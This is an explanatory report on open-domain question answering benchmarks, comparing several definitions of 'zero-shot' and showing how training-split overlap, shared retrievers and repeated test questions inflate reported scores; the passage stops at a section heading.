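# Training-data overlap and the meaning of "zero-shot" in question answering benchmarks

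## Open-domain question answering and its benchmarks

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. A system asked "Where was the 8th Dalai Lama born?" has to recall the answer or find it, often in a collection as large as Wikipedia. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark usually has a training split for teaching a system and a test split for scoring it. Many also have a development split, which researchers use to adjust settings before the final test.

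Researchers call a benchmark result "zero-shot" when the system has not trained on that benchmark, though they differ over what the word requires. Most question answering systems contain several trained parts, and one of them may have learned from the benchmark's training split, even though the label seems to rule this out. How much that matters depends on what the parts do and how the datasets were made.

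### From question to answer

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) described a system with clearly distinct parts. They split the December 2018 English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. One question they examined was "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?"

No model can read 21 million passages carefully for every question, so a retriever first selects a small number, here up to 100. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, a retriever that matches keywords ranked a passage about British Cycling first. That passage mentions England and Ireland several times but has nothing to do with the sea. DPR, the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained, returned a passage from the article "Irish Sea", although that passage does not contain the words "body of water".

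The passages then go to a reader, the model that produces the answer. In this system, the reader scores each passage on how likely it is to be the right one, picks the most promising span of words in each, and outputs the span from the highest-scoring passage. It can extract "Irish Sea" from the second passage, but no reader could extract that answer from the passage about cycling.

This reader also acts as a reranker because it scores the passages. A reranker processes the question and a passage together and reorders the retriever's shortlist. In other systems it is a separate model. Later designs replaced the extracting reader with a language model that generates the answer rather than copying it from a passage. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) gives RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder as early examples. A verifier may check the draft answer against the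 passages, and a query generator may reword the question before the search or generate questions for training a retriever.

Some models are used to build a system but don't run in it. In *BEIR*, a comparison of ten retrieval methods, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested a reranker trained to imitate three larger "teacher" models. This report uses "auxiliary model" to mean any trained model used in a system or in building it, other than the one that writes the answer. The term includes retrievers, rerankers, query generators, verifiers and teachers.

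An "open-book" system searches a collection of text for answers, while a "closed-book" system relies on what it stored in its parameters during training. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared both kinds on Natural Questions, a benchmark of Google searches. Fusion-in-Decoder, an open-book system, answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, and T5-11B, a much larger closed-book model, answered 36.6%. These figures date from 2020, but the distinction is still in use.

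### Keyword retrieval and dense retrieval

The keyword retriever that chose the cycling passage was BM25, the standard method for decades. It scores a passage by adding up points for each question word the passage contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less, and a correction keeps long passages from scoring high on length alone. BM25 needs no training on example questions, though researchers sometimes adjust its two settings on a development split.

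Dense retrieval does need training, and this report uses three terms for training. Pre-training teaches a model general patterns of language by having it predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples of a specific task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks, each phrased as a request with a good response, so that the model learns to follow requests in general.

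DPR is a fine-tuned retriever. It starts from two copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, one for questions and one for passages. Each copy turns its text into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the similarity of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of their two vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system computes all 21 million in advance. At test time it computes only the question's vector and finds the passage vectors nearest to it.

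For training, Karpukhin and colleagues used pairs of a question and a passage that answers it. For each question, fine-tuning minimises

−log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

where p⁺ is the right passage and the sum runs over wrong ones, p⁻. This pulls the question's vector towards the right passage and pushes it away from the others. The wrong passages come cheaply. The model processes 128 questions at a time, and the right passages for the other 127 serve as wrong ones for this question. To these the researchers added passages that BM25 ranks highly but that lack the answer.

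After fine-tuning on 58,880 questions from the Natural Questions training split, DPR found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. Just 1,000 training questions were enough for it to beat BM25 on the development split. With a reader of the same design behind each retriever, the share of correct answers rose from 32.6% with BM25 to 41.5% with DPR. Training the retriever can therefore change the final score by nearly nine points, even though a separate reader produces the answer.

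### Where the questions come from

Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) will come up more often than any other dataset. Its questions come from real Google queries of eight words or more, each entered by several people. Annotators saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short one where the page had them.

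The version now common in open-domain work is a later adaptation by Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), introduced in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded the page. Because Google had kept the original test split hidden, they tested on the original development split and held out a tenth of the training questions as a new development split.

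For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected questions written by quiz enthusiasts, such as "What is solid CO2 commonly called?", from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013) introduced WebQuestions, a smaller and older dataset, in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*. Its questions came from Google's search suggestions and its answers from Freebase, a database of facts.

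All three benchmarks use random splits, as Lewis and colleagues note. This is the normal way to make a test, but when many people ask the same things, rewordings of one question can appear in both the training and test sets.

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that need both. To answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a system must first identify Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. The researchers put the easier questions, including those that their own model already answered with confidence, into the training split. They then divided the remaining hard questions at random among the training, development and test splits. The test splits are not public (*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, 2020), and other researchers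 often evaluate on the development split instead. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, used 500 questions from it.

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) takes its name from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask things like how jellyfish function without brains and get answers of a paragraph or more. Fan and colleagues worried that a model could do well by memorising related examples. Instead of splitting the data at random, they measured the word overlap between every pair of questions, giving rare words more weight, and drew the development and test questions only from those without a close match. This guards against shared wording but can miss questions that mean the same thing in different words.

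The last of the six, MS MARCO, comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing. *MS MARCO* (2016) reports about a million anonymised queries, human-written answers and 8.8 million web passages. Retrieval researchers mostly use the dataset's passage-ranking task and report scores on its official development split. The task also has an official training split, which pairs questions with relevant passages.

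| Dataset | Source of questions | Training split | Questions commonly used for scoring | How the scoring questions were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open version) | Google searches | 79,168 | 3,610 | At random |
| TriviaQA (open version) | Quiz websites | 78,785 | 11,313 | At random |
| WebQuestions | Google suggestions | 3,417 | 2,032 | At random |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers | 90,564 | 7,405 | At random, from hard questions only |
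| ELI5 | Reddit | 237,000 | 25,000 | From questions with no close neighbour |
| MS MARCO (passage ranking) | Bing searches | 532,761 pairs | 6,980 | Official development split |

Four of the six benchmarks (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MS MARCO) are now scored on questions that were originally a development split, which anyone can download with the answers.

The training splits are just as easy to get, and researchers reuse them freely. Google offers Natural Questions as plain data files. MS MARCO's terms limit it to non-commercial research, but it has still become a standard training set for retrievers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) took 10,444 training questions and 1,056 test questions from ELI5, six years after the dataset appeared. The reuse is often indirect. Karpukhin and colleagues trained one version of DPR on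 Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and a fourth dataset together, and released their trained models. Any new system that uses that version therefore includes a component trained on all four training splits.

### How the scores work

For short answers the usual measure is exact match, the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer after some tidying. The tidying puts everything in lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Suppose a test has four questions:

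| Reference answer | System's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Irish Sea | The Irish Sea. | 1 |
| Tungsten | tungsten | 1 |
| William P. Hobby Airport | Hobby Airport | 0 |
| Zone Improvement Plan | Zone Improvement Program | 0 |

The exact match score is 2/4, or 50%. Most people would accept the third answer, but it scores zero. TriviaQA reduces this problem by accepting any alias that Wikipedia lists for the answer. This gives it an average of 13.7 acceptable answers per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions. Exact match is useless for answers as long as ELI5's, so Fan and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference.

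Retrievers have their own measure, nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each relevant passage earns credit, and the credit shrinks the further down the list it appears:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 10

Here relᵢ is 1 if the passage at rank i is relevant and 0 if not, although some datasets use finer grades. Dividing the DCG by that of a perfect ranking gives a number between 0 and 1. If a question has two relevant passages and the retriever places them first and third, the DCG is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂4 = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A perfect ranking would place them first and second, with a DCG of 1 + 1/log₂3 ≈ 1.63. The nDCG@10 is therefore 1.5/1.63, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average nDCG@10 over all its questions.

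### Collections of benchmarks

Thakur and colleagues assembled BEIR to test retrievers on material outside their training data. It contains 18 retrieval datasets from nine kinds of task, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA, and searches through biomedical papers, news and tweets. BEIR uses nDCG@10 for every dataset. Most of the retrievers compared had trained on MS MARCO, so the researchers reported MS MARCO scores separately and left them out of the zero-shot results.

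*MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) widened the scope to all embedding models, which turn text into vectors and include dense retrievers. It began with 58 datasets and took its retrieval section from BEIR. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models.

Results in BEIR show why a retriever's training data matters. The version of DPR trained on four question answering datasets scored 0.474 on Natural Questions, against 0.329 for BM25. It scored lower than BM25 on every other dataset in the comparison, often by a wide margin. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, it scored 0.127 against 0.465. Because Natural Questions was one of DPR's training datasets, Thakur and colleagues marked its score there as "in-domain" and not as zero-shot.

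The training split may not explain the whole win. ANCE, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO, also beat BM25 on Natural Questions, with a score of 0.446. Karpukhin and colleagues had also found some transfer when they tested DPR on WebQuestions after training it only on Natural Questions. It placed an answer among its top 20 passages for 69.9% of questions, compared with 55.0% for BM25 and 75.0% for the best version that had trained on WebQuestions. Only part of what a dense retriever learns therefore carries over to other question sets, and the rest is specific to its training questions.

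Suppose someone reports an exact match score on the Natural Questions test split for a language model that has never trained on the benchmark but reads passages retrieved by DPR. DPR has trained on tens of thousands of the benchmark's questions, so it is unclear what "zero-shot on Natural Questions" means for the system as a whole.

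## What "zero-shot" means in different research traditions

A language model that reads DPR's passages may or may not count as zero-shot on Natural Questions, because researchers use the word in at least five senses. In all five, some part of the system had no exposure of a certain kind to a certain target, and people who disagree about whether a system is zero-shot are disagreeing about which part, kind of exposure or target counts. The part might be a language model or a retriever. The exposure might be labelled training examples or a demonstration in the prompt, and the target might be a class of objects, a dataset or a whole type of task.

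### Classes with no training examples

The oldest sense comes from classification, where a system assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of classes. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) proposed giving a system a description of a new problem instead of examples. They tried this on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery.

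A year later, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, defined zero-shot learning as learning a classifier f: X → Y that must predict values of Y missing from its training examples. Their classifier works in two steps:

H(x) = L(S(x))

S turns the input into a list of properties, and L looks up the class whose properties are closest. If the properties are "is furry", "has a tail", "breathes underwater", "is carnivorous" and "moves slowly", a dog is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). A system that has never trained on a picture of a dog can still detect the fur and the tail, and find "dog" in the table of classes and their properties.

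Palatucci and colleagues tested the method on brain scans of nine people who were thinking about 60 different words. They trained the classifier on 58 words and had it decide which of the other two a scan belonged to. The properties came from people's answers to 218 questions about each word, such as "can you hold it?". The classifier was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier's table included the properties of the two missing words, but the classifier had no labelled scans for them. Even in this early work, then, "zero" referred to only one kind of exposure. Image researchers later drew a further distinction. *Generating Visual Representations for Zero-Shot Classification* (2017) describes an "inductive" version, in which the system has no images from the unseen classes, and a "transductive" version, in which it has the images but not their labels.

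### Image features trained on the "unseen" classes

For many image classifiers of this kind, developers first ran each picture through a neural network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained the classifier on that network's output. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes with the test classes of four popular benchmarks and found that some of the supposedly unseen classes were in both. These included the chimpanzee, giant panda and leopard in AWA, a benchmark of animals.

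Xian and colleagues then drew new splits with no ImageNet classes in the test set, and ran ten methods on both the old and new splits. The last two columns give the methods' average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test classes | Of these, in ImageNet | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA (animals) | 10 | 6 | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 12 | 7 | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 72 | 6 | 52.7% | 50.5% |
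| CUB (birds) | 50 | 1 | 47.6% | 47.2% |

The average on AWA fell by 16 points. The best method on the old split dropped from 78.6% to 59.9%, and another method took the lead with 65.6%. Scores on CUB and SUN, which had little overlap, hardly changed.

The aPY result is harder to explain, because more than half of its test classes were in ImageNet and the average still did not fall. The new splits also contain different classes, and the aPY test grew from 2,644 images to 7,924, so a change in difficulty could hide or exaggerate the effect of the overlap. Xian and colleagues also found that, on the old splits, every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest. This comparison does not involve the new splits, but the overlapping classes may simply be easier to recognise.

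They found a second case in the results for a method called SYNC. Its reported score on SUN was 62.8% with a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes that shares classes with SUN's test set. With the ImageNet network, the score was 59.1%.

Xian and colleagues argued that training the feature network is part of training the model, so its data must not include the test classes either. In this report's terms, they were widening P to include an auxiliary model, the feature network. Others accepted the argument. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports a similar fall in accuracy on the new splits, and *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) treats the overlap as a violation of the zero-shot rule. The same problem arose in video, where researchers often pre-train on Kinetics, a large dataset of human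 actions. The split in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) leaves out any test class that resembles a pre-training class in appearance or meaning, even if their names differ.

### No examples in the prompt

In language model research, the meaning of "zero-shot" changed within about a year. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI called GPT-2's results zero-shot because the model had not trained on data specific to the test tasks. The term still described the training data, as it had in image classification.

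Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, defined "zero-shot" by what the model is given at test time. They compared three ways of giving a task to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, without updating its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains a plain-language instruction and no worked examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, with no passages to read, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly in the zero-shot setting, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more.

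Those three scores come from the same model with the same training data, so the differences between them show how much the worked examples helped, not what the training data contained. Brown and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their terms were meant to "remain agnostic" on whether a model learns a task during the test or recognises patterns from its training. They checked separately for test questions in the training data.

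Brown and colleagues' definition of "zero-shot" is still in use. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces it with their original example, in which the model has to translate "cheese" into French.

### Task types left out of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning made it harder to judge from the prompt what a model had already seen. The prompt may contain no worked examples even though the model was trained on thousands of them, phrased as very similar prompts. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, therefore needed a rule for deciding what their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, had not seen.

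"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" groups 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering. It counts a dataset as unseen only if the model's instruction tuning included no dataset from the same cluster. Each cluster tested therefore required a separate model, tuned on the other clusters.

Leaving out only the tested cluster was not always enough, because some clusters were closely related. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases resembles natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, so Wei and colleagues left out both clusters when they tested either one. They did the same with reading comprehension that requires common sense, which overlaps with two other clusters.

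The closed-book cluster contained Natural Questions, TriviaQA and two sets of science questions. A more permissive rule, which Wei and colleagues attribute to some earlier work, leaves out only the dataset being tested. Under that rule, a model could train on TriviaQA and still count as zero-shot on Natural Questions, which the cluster rule does not allow. The cluster rule still left ordinary reading comprehension in the training mix, so the model had been trained to answer questions about a given passage. It also applied only to instruction tuning, not to pre-training.

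Sanh and colleagues also held out whole types of task when they built T0, a smaller instruction-tuned model.

FLAN's headline result was that it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, also zero-shot. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues used the prompt wording that scored best on the development split, where one was available. The result therefore depends on labelled examples from the target datasets, even though the model never trained on them. The paper also reports the average score over all the wordings.

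### No training on the evaluation dataset

Retrieval researchers define zero-shot relative to a dataset. In BEIR, Thakur and colleagues counted a result as zero-shot when the retriever had not trained on the test dataset's queries or relevance labels, which record the passages that are relevant to each query. Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same definition in *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, allowing labelled data from the target only for testing. They note that this differs from zero-shot learning in general, which they take to mean using no labelled data at all. Under the retrieval definitions, a retriever trained on 502,939 labelled queries from MS MARCO can still be zero-shot on Natural Questions.

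Ren and colleagues measured how much worse a retriever performs under this rule. They trained the dense retriever RocketQAv2 separately on each of the two datasets and tested both versions on both datasets. They report MRR@10 on a scale of 0 to 100. This metric averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage across queries, counting zero when no relevant passage is in the top ten.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
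|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3 | 18.7 |
| RocketQAv2 trained on MS MARCO | 50.8 | 38.8 |
| RocketQAv2 trained on Natural Questions | 61.1 | 22.4 |

Training on the target dataset's own questions raised scores by about 10 points on Natural Questions and 16 on MS MARCO. Each version beat BM25 on the dataset it had not trained on, but the version trained on Natural Questions did so by less than 4 points. A zero-shot retrieval score therefore depends heavily on which other dataset the model was trained on.

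The MTEB leaderboard treats "zero-shot" as a matter of degree. Its zero-shot score for an embedding model is the share of a benchmark's datasets that do not appear in the training data the model's developers declare, so the score is only as reliable as that declaration.

Benchmark designers can also choose datasets that developers are less likely to have used in training. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) intended the second English version of the benchmark in *MMTEB* to be zero-shot, so they left out MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which developers often fine-tune on. This makes overlap less likely for a typical model but cannot rule it out for a particular one.

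### The five senses in one form

| Sense | Part (P) | Excluded exposure (K) | Target (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen classes (image classification) | Classifier | Labelled examples | Certain classes |
| Prompt-only (GPT-3) | Language model | Worked examples in the prompt, weight updates for the test | The task being tested |
| Held-out task type (FLAN, T0) | Language model | Instruction tuning | Every dataset of that type |
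| Unseen dataset (BEIR) | Retriever | Training on queries or relevance labels | The evaluation dataset |
| Declared data (MTEB) | Embedding model | Declared use of the training split | Each dataset in the benchmark |

This notation makes the disputes easier to locate. Xian and colleagues counted the feature network as part of the system, so they disagreed with earlier image researchers about P. OpenAI's definitions for GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in K. Wei and colleagues changed T from the single dataset used in earlier work to a cluster of datasets.

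The table does not cover the use of labelled examples to choose settings, and practice varies. Xian and colleagues held that tuning a method on the test classes breaks the zero-shot assumption, and asked researchers to tune on a separate set of classes. Wei and colleagues chose prompts using the target's development split. Ram, Shachaf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision*, added BM25's scores to those of their own retriever. Earlier researchers had tuned the balance between the two on each dataset, but Ram and colleagues gave both equal weight because the balance could not be tuned without labelled data.

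### Two retrievers that train without labelled pairs

Ram and colleagues trained their retriever, Spider, without any questions. They built its training examples from phrases that occur in more than one passage of the same Wikipedia article. The article on Aaron, for example, has two passages that contain "the priesthood for himself and his male descendants". They cut a window of 5 to 30 words around the phrase in one passage and used it in place of a question. Spider learned to pick out the other passage from a large batch. In some examples they deleted the phrase from the window, so that Spider could not rely on matching words alone.

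Spider is zero-shot in every sense that concerns questions or labels. It was trained on the benchmark's text collection, the same 21 million Wikipedia passages that it later searches, but none of the five senses rules out such training.

Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever*, took a different route with ART. They described the goal as training a retriever "in a zero-shot manner, i.e., without using question-passage pairs". ART does use questions, however, and they come from the benchmarks' own training splits. Training works as follows:

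1. ART takes a training question, such as "Where is the bowling hall of fame located?", and retrieves a few dozen passages.
2. A pre-trained language model, the teacher, reads each passage with the instruction to write a question based on it. It does not write one. Instead, the researchers record how probable the real question is, word by word:

   score(z) = (1/|q|) Σ log p(qₜ | q₁ … qₜ₋₁, z)

   where z is the passage, q is the question and |q| is its length. A passage about the museum in Arlington makes the question far more probable than one about a song called "Hall of Fame".
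3. The scores become a probability for each passage, and the retriever adjusts its own probabilities to match.

The teacher's scores replace the human labels. Sachan and colleagues collected the results in the following table, which shows how often each retriever's top 20 passages contained an answer.

| Retriever | Use of the target's training split | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
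|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | None | 62.9% | 76.4% | 62.4% |
| Spider | None | 68.3% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| DPR | Questions with passages | 78.4% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| ART (T0 as teacher) | Questions only | 81.6% | 82.9% | 75.7% |

ART beat DPR on all three without any labelled pairs. The retriever it started from scored 59.8% on Natural Questions, so training on unlabelled questions added almost 22 points. Part of this gain comes from the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter model, and these figures don't separate its contribution from that of the questions. They do show that a system can gain a great deal from a training split without its labels. Using the same term for ART and Spider without further explanation would be misleading, and Sachan and colleagues listed them under separate headings.

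ART had two further kinds of exposure. Sachan and colleagues used the development split, including its answers, to choose which saved version of the retriever to keep. T0 had also been instruction-tuned, so a complete account of ART's exposure would have to include T0's training datasets.

### How the senses handle hard cases

The next table applies four of the senses to systems like these. Each sense was written for one part of a system, but here it applies to any trained part. The table omits the unseen-class sense because answers to open-domain questions do not form a fixed set of classes. The language model in the last row has never been trained on the target or on similar tasks.

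| System | Prompt-only | Held-out task type | Unseen dataset | Declared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model instruction-tuned on the target's training split, prompted without examples | Yes | No | No | No, if declared |
| ART | Does not apply | No | Depends on whether bare questions count | No, if declared |
| Spider | Does not apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen language model with a retriever trained on the target | Yes | Language model only | Language model only | Language model only |

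The "yes" in the first row depends on how one reads Brown and colleagues, who ruled out weight updates and classed training on a task-specific dataset as fine-tuning. If that rule covers everything the developer did before release, the model is not zero-shot in their sense either. If it applies only once the evaluator receives the finished model, only the prompt matters. Brown and colleagues did not have to choose between these readings, because GPT-3 had not been instruction-tuned.

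Whether ART fits the "unseen dataset" sense depends on a similar detail. Ren and colleagues restrict the target's *labelled* data to testing, which allows ART to train on target questions without their passages, since those questions have no labels. But they also describe the setting as one with no training data available from the target, and ART doesn't meet that description. It doesn't meet the BEIR sense either, which excludes queries as well as labels.

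The language model in the last row is zero-shot in every sense, so the whole system can be called zero-shot even though the label describes only the language model. The retriever's training still affects the answers, as the gain from replacing BM25 with DPR showed.

### For and against the prompt-only sense

The prompt-only sense has two advantages. It matches the situation of someone who types a request and has no examples to offer. Brown and colleagues called this the most convenient setting, and thought that for some tasks it was the closest to how people work. The prompt-only sense is also easy to check, because anyone who can read the prompt can see whether it contains worked examples. An outsider who wants to confirm that a model never trained on Natural Questions, by contrast, needs a full record of its training data.

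Defining zero-shot by the absence of examples in the prompt does not show whether a model can generalise, meaning handle questions unlike those in training. If one model has memorised the whole training split and another has never encountered it, both are zero-shot when given the same prompt without examples, and the first may score higher only because of what it memorised. A low score can also mislead. Brown and colleagues noted that an instruction alone may leave the expected format unclear, which makes some zero-shot tests "unfairly hard". Exact-match scoring marks a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so a model trained on the benchmark's style of answer has an advantage even if it knows no more.

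For someone choosing a model to use as is, the prompt-only sense of "zero-shot" may be all that matters. But it cannot support a claim that a system will do equally well on new questions, because that depends on what every part of the system was trained on. A paper can easily report the two facts separately. For a language model that reads DPR's passages, it would state that the prompt contained no worked examples and that the retriever was trained on the Natural Questions training split.

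## Test questions that repeat training questions

A retriever trained on the Natural Questions training split may have learned some of the test answers, even though it has not trained on any test question. For example, the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie" and the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" have the same answer, Jason Marsden. Training moves the vector of the training question towards that of a passage that names Marsden, and the test question, which differs by one word, should get nearly the same vector. The retriever can then find the right passage even if it is bad at new questions. A closed-book model can similarly answer the test question by storing the training answer in its parameters.

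### Question overlap and answer overlap

Lewis and colleagues, who reported this pair, measured how common such repeats are in three benchmarks. None of the three has a question that appears word for word in both the training and test splits, so a search for exact copies would find nothing. They defined two looser kinds of overlap:

- A test question has answer overlap if at least one training question shares an accepted answer with it. The two questions can be about entirely different things.
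- A test question has question overlap if at least one training question is a paraphrase of it and has the same answer.

A program can find answer overlap by normalizing the answers as exact match does and then comparing them. Question overlap needs human judgement, because automatic methods miss some paraphrases and wrongly flag other pairs. Lewis and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 test questions at random from each benchmark. For each one, a program listed training questions whose answer matched the test answer, contained it or formed part of it. If there were more than 50, it kept the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. A test question with an empty list counted as new. Three expert annotators searched the other lists for paraphrases of the test questions.

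Two annotators checked the same 100 examples and agreed on 93% of them. Two people who each marked a random third of the questions would agree on about 56% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.85.

| Benchmark | Question overlap | Answer overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
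| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because its long lists of accepted answers give each question more chances to match. Most repeated questions were easy to recognise. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by a word or two, 14 took some skill with paraphrases to recognise, and 5 took real understanding. In one of the harder pairs, one question asks for the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert lived, and the other asks for the English island that shares its name with a 1970s folk-rock band. Repeated test questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates each in the training split.

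These shares are probably slightly too low, because the annotators checked only training questions with similar answers. The shares also count only repeats from each benchmark's own training split, although questions can recur across datasets.

### Scores with and without overlap

Lewis and colleagues used the annotations to divide each test into three groups: questions that repeat a training question ("question overlap"), new questions whose answer occurs in the training split ("answer overlap only"), and questions whose answer does not occur there ("no overlap"). They then scored seven systems on each group.

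RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) and DPR with its own reader were the open-book systems. T5-11B and BART, a much smaller language model, were closed-book. The other two systems were simple lookup programs that find the most similar training question and return its answer. One compares questions by TF-IDF, which measures shared words and gives rare words more weight, and the other compares the vectors that DPR produces for questions. The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions.

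| System | Whole test | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| RAG | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| DPR with reader | 41.3% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Lookup with DPR vectors | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Lookup with TF-IDF | 22.2% | 56.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

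The lookup programs can only give answers that appear in the training split. Even so, the one that uses DPR's vectors came within two points of FiD on repeated questions and narrowly beat BART on the whole test. T5-11B had the best score on repeated questions but correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions with no overlap. It had also trained on the development split, so it may have seen a few repeats that the annotators did not count.

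The other two benchmarks show the same pattern. Lewis and colleagues had no comparable TriviaQA result for T5-11B and no WebQuestions result for FiD.

| System | TriviaQA: question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap | WebQuestions: question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 87.5% | 66.9% | 42.8% | – | – | – |
| RAG | 82.7% | 54.7% | 29.2% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 21.1% |
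| DPR with reader | 80.4% | 59.6% | 31.6% | 74.1% | 39.8% | 22.2% |
| T5-11B | – | – | – | 82.1% | 44.5% | 22.0% |
| BART | 67.3% | 16.3% | 0.8% | 71.5% | 20.7% | 1.6% |
| Lookup with DPR vectors | 81.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Lookup with TF-IDF | 68.8% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 0.0% |

Lookup with DPR's vectors beat the full DPR system on the repeated questions in both benchmarks. In the published version of their paper, Lewis and colleagues reported an average gap of 61 points between repeated and non-repeated questions. They had reported 63 in an earlier version.

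### How much of the total comes from repeated questions

The group scores and the overlap shares together show where a system's correct answers come from. On Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test has question overlap. Another 63.6 − 32.5 = 31.1% has answer overlap only, and the remaining 36.4% has no overlap. Weighting each group's score by its size approximately reproduces the total:

FiD: 0.325 × 71.3 + 0.311 × 48.3 + 0.364 × 34.5 = 23.17 + 15.02 + 12.56 = 50.75

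BART: 0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 = 21.97 + 3.17 + 0.29 = 25.43

Repeated questions account for about 46% of FiD's correct answers (23.17/50.75) and about 86% of BART's (21.97/25.43). The same calculation gives 54% for RAG, 56% for DPR and 71% for T5-11B.

The sums fall slightly short of the reported totals of 51.4 and 26.5 because they combine figures from different sets of questions. The totals and the answer overlap cover all 3,610 test questions, but the annotators looked for paraphrases of only 1,000, so the 32.5% has a margin of error of about three points either way. The subtraction also assumes that every repeated question has answer overlap, which may not hold in a few cases where the two answers only partly match.

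Without the repeated questions, FiD would score about 41%, T5-11B 15% and BART 5%. FiD's lead over T5-11B would grow from 15 points to about 26. The repeated questions thus hid much of the difference between a system that can look things up and one that answers mostly from memory.

Repetition may account for less than 46% of FiD's correct answers, because FiD reads passages from Wikipedia and might have answered many of the repeated questions anyway. Repeated questions may also be easier, since people often ask about well-known subjects. Lewis and colleagues noted that common answers, such as countries and small numbers, are less likely in the "no overlap" group, so rarer answers may explain part of the drop in that group.

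### New combinations and unfamiliar names

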